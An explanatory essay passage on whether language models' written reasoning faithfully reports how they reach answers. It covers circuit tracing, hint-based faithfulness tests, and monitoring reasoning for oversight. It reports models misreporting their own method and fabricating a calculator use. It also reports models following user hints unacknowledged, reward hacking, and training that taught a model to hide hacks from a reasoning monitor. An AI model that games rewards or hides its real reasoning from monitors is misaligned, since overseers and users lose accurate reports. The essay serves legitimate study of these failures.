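Other trials from 2026 have also found that the three outcomes do not always change together. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) used mathematical word problems to test written reasoning rearranged for ordinary readers. People found it more useful and easier to use than the standard kind, but their trust and their accuracy in judging the answers did not change significantly. The rearranged reasoning was considerably longer, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (2026)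 cites a finding that highlighting parts of written reasoning can help people recognise correct answers but can also make incorrect ones persuasive.

*PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that shows the claims in a model's answer about research papers beside the evidence for them. The interface lowered people's stated trust without significantly changing how much they relied on the answers. Measuring only stated trust would have suggested that the interface had made them more careful.

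Sources were the most successful addition in Kim's experiment, but they have limits. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), they raised trust more than any other feature when the question was factual or technical, but people largely ignored them when it was a matter of opinion. Trust also didn't always match the quality of the answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they only weakly support the answer. A citation helps a user reject a wrong answer only if someone reads the cited source.

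Thinking about a system's output before accepting it takes effort, and most people in these experiments had little reason to make it. One approach is cognitive forcing, which means designing the system so that people have to do this thinking, for example by committing to their own answer first. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports that this may reduce overreliance but requires more work from the user.

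## Tests of whether language models report their own reasoning accurately

A language model usually writes its reasoning before its answer. That reasoning may describe how the model reached the answer, or it may argue for an answer the model would have given anyway. Suppose the toy lender replaces its formula with a language model, which writes that the applicant's debt is high and then recommends refusal. A loan officer can judge whether debt is a good reason to refuse, but can't tell whether the model would have approved the same applicant at a different address.

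Language models write text one small piece, or token, at a time, computing each token from all the text before it, including their own earlier output. A model doing a long multiplication can therefore write down a partial result and use it later, as a person uses scratch paper. In that case the text is part of the computation that produces the answer, unlike an explanation written afterward.

A model's answer doesn't have to depend on its written reasoning. The model still has the question as input when it answers, and that may be enough to determine the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting written reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), models could still reach the correct answer. If the answer stays the same after such changes, it probably didn't depend on the written reasoning,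 although the model may also have corrected a mistake without writing that it had.

### How a model added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the clearest examples of a model giving a good argument instead of reporting how it computed the answer. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had "added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens".

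The model described adding 36 and 59 by the method children learn at school, but the researchers had traced a different method inside it, with two parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other path found the last digit using a memorised table of one-digit sums, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combined the two results to get 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

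The model's description is partly right, since 6 + 9 did matter. But nothing in the traced paths corresponds to carrying the 1 or to adding 3, 5 and 1. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add and to explain addition by separate processes. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, which describe the school method.

The description works well as a justification because anyone can follow the steps and confirm that the answer is 95, which is all an end user needs if they only want the right total. But a developer who took it for a record of how the model computed the answer could look for faults in the wrong place. Mistakes in the school method often come from a forgotten carry, so the developer might test only sums that need one. With the traced method, the model could also get 32 + 53 wrong, which needs no carry. If the rough path overestimated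 the sum by more than 5, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 95 instead of 85.

### How the researchers traced the paths

The tracing method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. It works roughly like this:

1. The researchers train a stand-in for part of the model. It replaces the model's artificial neurons, which each do many unrelated jobs, with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, such as "ends in 9".
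2. They run the stand-in on one prompt. For each difference between its activations and the original model's, they add a correction that they can't interpret.
3. They draw a graph of the features that were active and how strongly each one influenced the others, and remove the parts that contributed little to the output.
4. They group related features by hand and give each group a label.
5. They go back to the original model, suppress or swap some of the features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

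The last step matters most because the graph describes only the stand-in until then. The researchers tested the last-digit path on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for which the model had to supply the year, 1995. The journal's volumes count up from 1959, so the year is another case of 36 + 59, and the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active here too. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

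Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Even in those, they write, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also doesn't trace what caused the model's attention, the part that moves information from one word to another. So the experiment is good evidence that the model used the two paths, but it can't rule out another step that the graph missed.

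### Working backwards from a suggested answer

The model explained the sum after giving its answer, when it no longer needed to work anything out. Lindsey and colleagues also traced three cases in which the same model wrote its steps before its answer, and the steps matched the model's actual computation in only one of them.

In the faithful case, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as its text implied. When the researchers added different suggested final answers to the prompt, the model still got 8 for the square root of 64 and reached the correct result.

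The other two cases involved the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly. In one, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation, so it was probably guessing. In the other, the prompt said that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine, then multiplied by 5 to get 4. When the prompt suggested other answers, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the suggested number.

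A user would see a calculation and an answer that matched their own. The match would look like independent confirmation, although the model had taken its answer from the user.

### The hint test

Tracing a single answer can take hours, so most researchers use a cheaper test that treats the model as a closed box. It goes through four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
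3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the written reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the fraction of switched answers for which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. If hints change 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledges the hint for 50 of them, the rate is 25%. The rate excludes cases where the hint didn't change the answer, because there was no influence to report.

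A model that is unsure may also switch to the hinted answer by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using only questions the model answered correctly without the hint, and by leaving out the multiple-choice options so that the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning gave other reasons for those answers.

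Those were ordinary models that researchers had prompted to think step by step. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long reasoning before they answer, and Chen and colleagues tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length did not indicate that an explanation was honest.

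Chen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for using the hints. The models used the hints more, but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it in ordinary benchmark questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers, with a different argument each time. For instance, a model might answer yes both when asked whether the Rhine is longer than the Elbe and when asked whether the Elbe is longer than the Rhine. Each argument might look fine alone, but at least one must be wrong. The paper found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

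### Results for models from 2026

Young repeated Chen's test on 12 models with publicly available weights, mostly released between late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The five kinds of text hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of those cases (69.7%).

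The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. Two models with 32 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Young suggests that training methods matter more, which is plausible, but the 12 models differ in too many ways to show which part of their training is responsible.

These figures are much higher than Chen's, but the results for DeepSeek-R1, which three groups have tested, suggest that the difference is not due to models becoming more honest.

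| Test of DeepSeek-R1 | Rate of acknowledgement |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | 59% |
| Young, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 74.8% |
| Young, with keyword rules and three other models as judges | 94.8% |

The 59% figure comes from *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025). Young gives three likely reasons for the gap between 39% and 74.8%: the newer hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. The last two rows of the table describe the same responses, so the 20-point difference between them comes entirely from the judging method.

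Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an acknowledgement. The keyword rules accepted any mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. The results for each kind of hint show the effect of this difference.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keyword rules and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
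| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contains an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

When the model switched to the professor's answer, its reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but often argued for the answer on its merits, as if the professor's agreement were a coincidence. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) handles such cases by using three labels instead of two. Its judge decides whether the text never mentions the hint, mentions it without relying on it, or uses it as a reason. A mention without reliance is still useful to a developer, because it is a clue that the hint may have influenced the answer. An end user would probably conclude that the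 model had checked the professor's answer and found it correct.

In the stricter column, models acknowledged hints that involved cheating most often and social pressure least often. Young cites a similar result for DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones on 445 logic puzzles. This is somewhat reassuring for developers looking for rule-breaking. It is less reassuring for chatbot users, because the cues they give by accident are mostly social, such as mentioning which answer they are hoping for. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that faithfulness also depends on where in the input such a cue appears.

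Comparisons within a single test are more reliable than comparisons between tests. Chua and Evans gave DeepSeek-R1 and an ordinary DeepSeek model the same cues, and R1 described their influence 59% of the time, while the ordinary model did so only 7% of the time. Training models to reason in writing therefore seems to have made the text more faithful. Young also gave 12 models identical hints, and the 50-point gap between the best and the worst is too large to attribute to the judge.

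A low rate of mentioning the hint doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is false. The text may accurately report several considerations that influenced the answer but leave out the hint. It would still fail Weller's standard that a faithful explanation must give the whole truth. It would also lack the information a developer most needs, because the hint changed the answer.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

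Training can unintentionally make written reasoning less faithful. Developers commonly improve reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. This training can also teach models to take shortcuts, known as reward hacking, as in the 2025 auditing exercise.

Suppose a programming task gives 1 point for passing a set of tests. Honest work passes 60% of the time, and a shortcut always passes. The developers then let the grader read the model's reasoning and deduct half a point if it mentions a shortcut.

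| Attempt | Average score without the penalty | Average score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning mentions | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning doesn't mention | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The model gains nothing by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning until the penalty is added, after which it earns the most reward by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. The developers wanted honest work to earn the most reward, but the grader can penalise only what it detects. As training continues, the reasoning comes to include only considerations that the grader does not penalise. It then justifies the model's answer instead of recording how the model reached it, even though nobody asked for a justification.

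Google found something close to this by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe the company's approach to the safety of its Gemini 4 Argon model, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any model that Google released. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

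- Words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the model's solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working well. For every 1,000 hacks at the start, the reasoning left out 112. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the features that go with them did, there would have been 1,260 by the end, and the reasoning would have left out about 459, roughly four times as many. The number of hacks it did mention would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. That drop is much smaller than 61%, so the model must also have used fewer of the telltale words when it did mention a hack.

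Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty was calculated without the reasoning. In the second run, the model wrote about hacking roughly as often at the end as at the beginning. Google takes this as evidence that the penalty itself made the model write less about hacking in the first run.

Other companies have made the same kind of mistake, apparently with less harm. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, graders could read the written reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and Anthropic has accidentally graded reasoning too. OpenAI argued that this had not made its models' reasoning less useful for monitoring, and the outside reviewer mostly agreed. The amount of training pressure on the reasoning may explain the difference in harm. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper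 from March 2025, found that a little training against a monitor of the reasoning made models more capable and better behaved, but too much taught them to hide their intentions.

Keeping graders away from the reasoning may not be enough to keep it accurate. In the toy tasks of *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, an early research note, training penalised models only for admitting in their final output that they had cheated, but the admission disappeared from their reasoning as well. Nearly every company trains its models to give final answers that users find acceptable, so some pressure towards justification may be hard to avoid.

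### Why developers still read written reasoning

Most researchers who find these failures don't conclude that developers should ignore written reasoning. Young, following earlier work, distinguishes between text that describes the computation perfectly and text that reliably reveals certain kinds of behaviour. A developer who wants to catch cheating needs only the second kind. A note like "the tests only check three inputs, so hard-code those" is useful even if it leaves out everything else that influenced the program.

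*CoT Monitoring* provides direct evidence from a test in which OpenAI had one language model read another's reasoning on programming tasks. Reading the reasoning was far more effective at catching reward hacking than watching only the model's actions and outputs. GPT-4o successfully monitored o3-mini, a more capable model. This is encouraging for developers, who will increasingly have to supervise models more capable than their monitoring tools.

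There is also reason to expect a model's written reasoning to be most informative on hard tasks, where mistakes would be most serious. These tasks require many steps, and a model that can't do them all internally has to write some of them down. The model that added 36 and 59 didn't need written steps, so its description could differ from its method without affecting the answer. A model that needs its notes can't replace them with an unrelated story and still reach the answer. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI systems, describes an experiment in which two Gemini models could not disguise their reasoning on difficult science questions without becoming considerably less accurate.

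The argument has a gap, because a model may need to write out steps for most of a problem while something it leaves out affects its decision. A language model assessing a complicated loan might have to write out the applicant's debts and monthly payments, but could still treat a borderline case differently because of the postcode. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* makes the general claim in its title. The hint tests are consistent with this, since the questions were often hard and the models did plenty of written work on them.

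For this reason, researchers tend to describe written reasoning as useful but fragile. Bengio, Bloom and colleagues (2025), including staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, call it a "unique opportunity for AI safety", but say that monitoring it is imperfect and misses some misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues write that this monitoring has been effective at detecting misbehaviour but might stop being effective under different training methods or as models grow. They propose tests that would let developers notice if this happened.

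Developments in 2026 lend some support to the worry. Cheng wrote in October that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over the content of its written reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a September news report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of steps. A model that can work out more without writing has to write out its reasoning for fewer tasks.

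Developers can make up for some of this by testing what the reasoning suggests, as they do with clues from internal tools. If the reasoning mentions a professor, a developer can remove the professor from the prompt and run the model again. This check works even if the reasoning is unfaithful, but if the reasoning leaves out an influence that nobody suspects, the developer won't know to test for it.

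### What companies show users and keep for themselves

Developers at the large AI companies can read all of a model's reasoning, but users often see only a summary or the answer. OpenAI set this pattern in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model, by hiding the full reasoning and showing users a model-generated summary. It cited user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the reasoning. OpenAI said the reasoning would be useful for monitoring only if the model could express its thoughts freely, so it didn't want to train the reasoning to follow its policies or please users. It also didn't want to show users reasoning that hadn't been trained in this way.

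Anthropic was more open at first. In February 2025 it let users read the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partly to make the model's answers easier to check. It warned that the text might not represent what was really happening in the model. With the Claude 4 models that May, it began using a smaller model to summarise long reasoning. Developers who needed the full text could apply for access.

OpenAI's reason about monitoring is good, given what happened in Google's training run. If the same text has to inform developers and reassure users, there will be pressure to make it reassuring. A separate text for users should relieve some of that pressure, and more of it if a separate model writes the text. OpenAI describes monitoring written reasoning as one layer of its safety work, alongside safety training, tests of behaviour and automated code review. It finds its current models' reasoning generally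 easy to monitor, but expects this may not last. The competitive reason, by contrast, benefits the company but not the user.

The arrangement leaves users with much less information. Young searched the 12 models' reasoning, and then their final answers, for words connected with each hint.

| | Reasoning mentions the hint | Final answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 models | 87.5% | 28.6% |
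| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |

Searching for words is a crude method, and Young treats the figures as approximate. Young's conclusion that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement goes further than the evidence. The models were asked to select one option, and an answer that does only that leaves out how the model chose it. Whatever the cause, someone reading only GPT-OSS-120B's final answers would never have learned about a hint that its reasoning mentioned nine times out of ten. Users of DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the most faithful reasoning of the 12 models, would have learned almost as little from its final answers.

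Summaries fall between the reasoning and the answer, and summarizing can lose information. If the reasoning acknowledged 70% of the influential hints and the summary kept half of those acknowledgements, the user would learn of 35% of the hints. Even an accurate summary of the reasoning can mislead, because it carries over the reasoning's omissions and errors.
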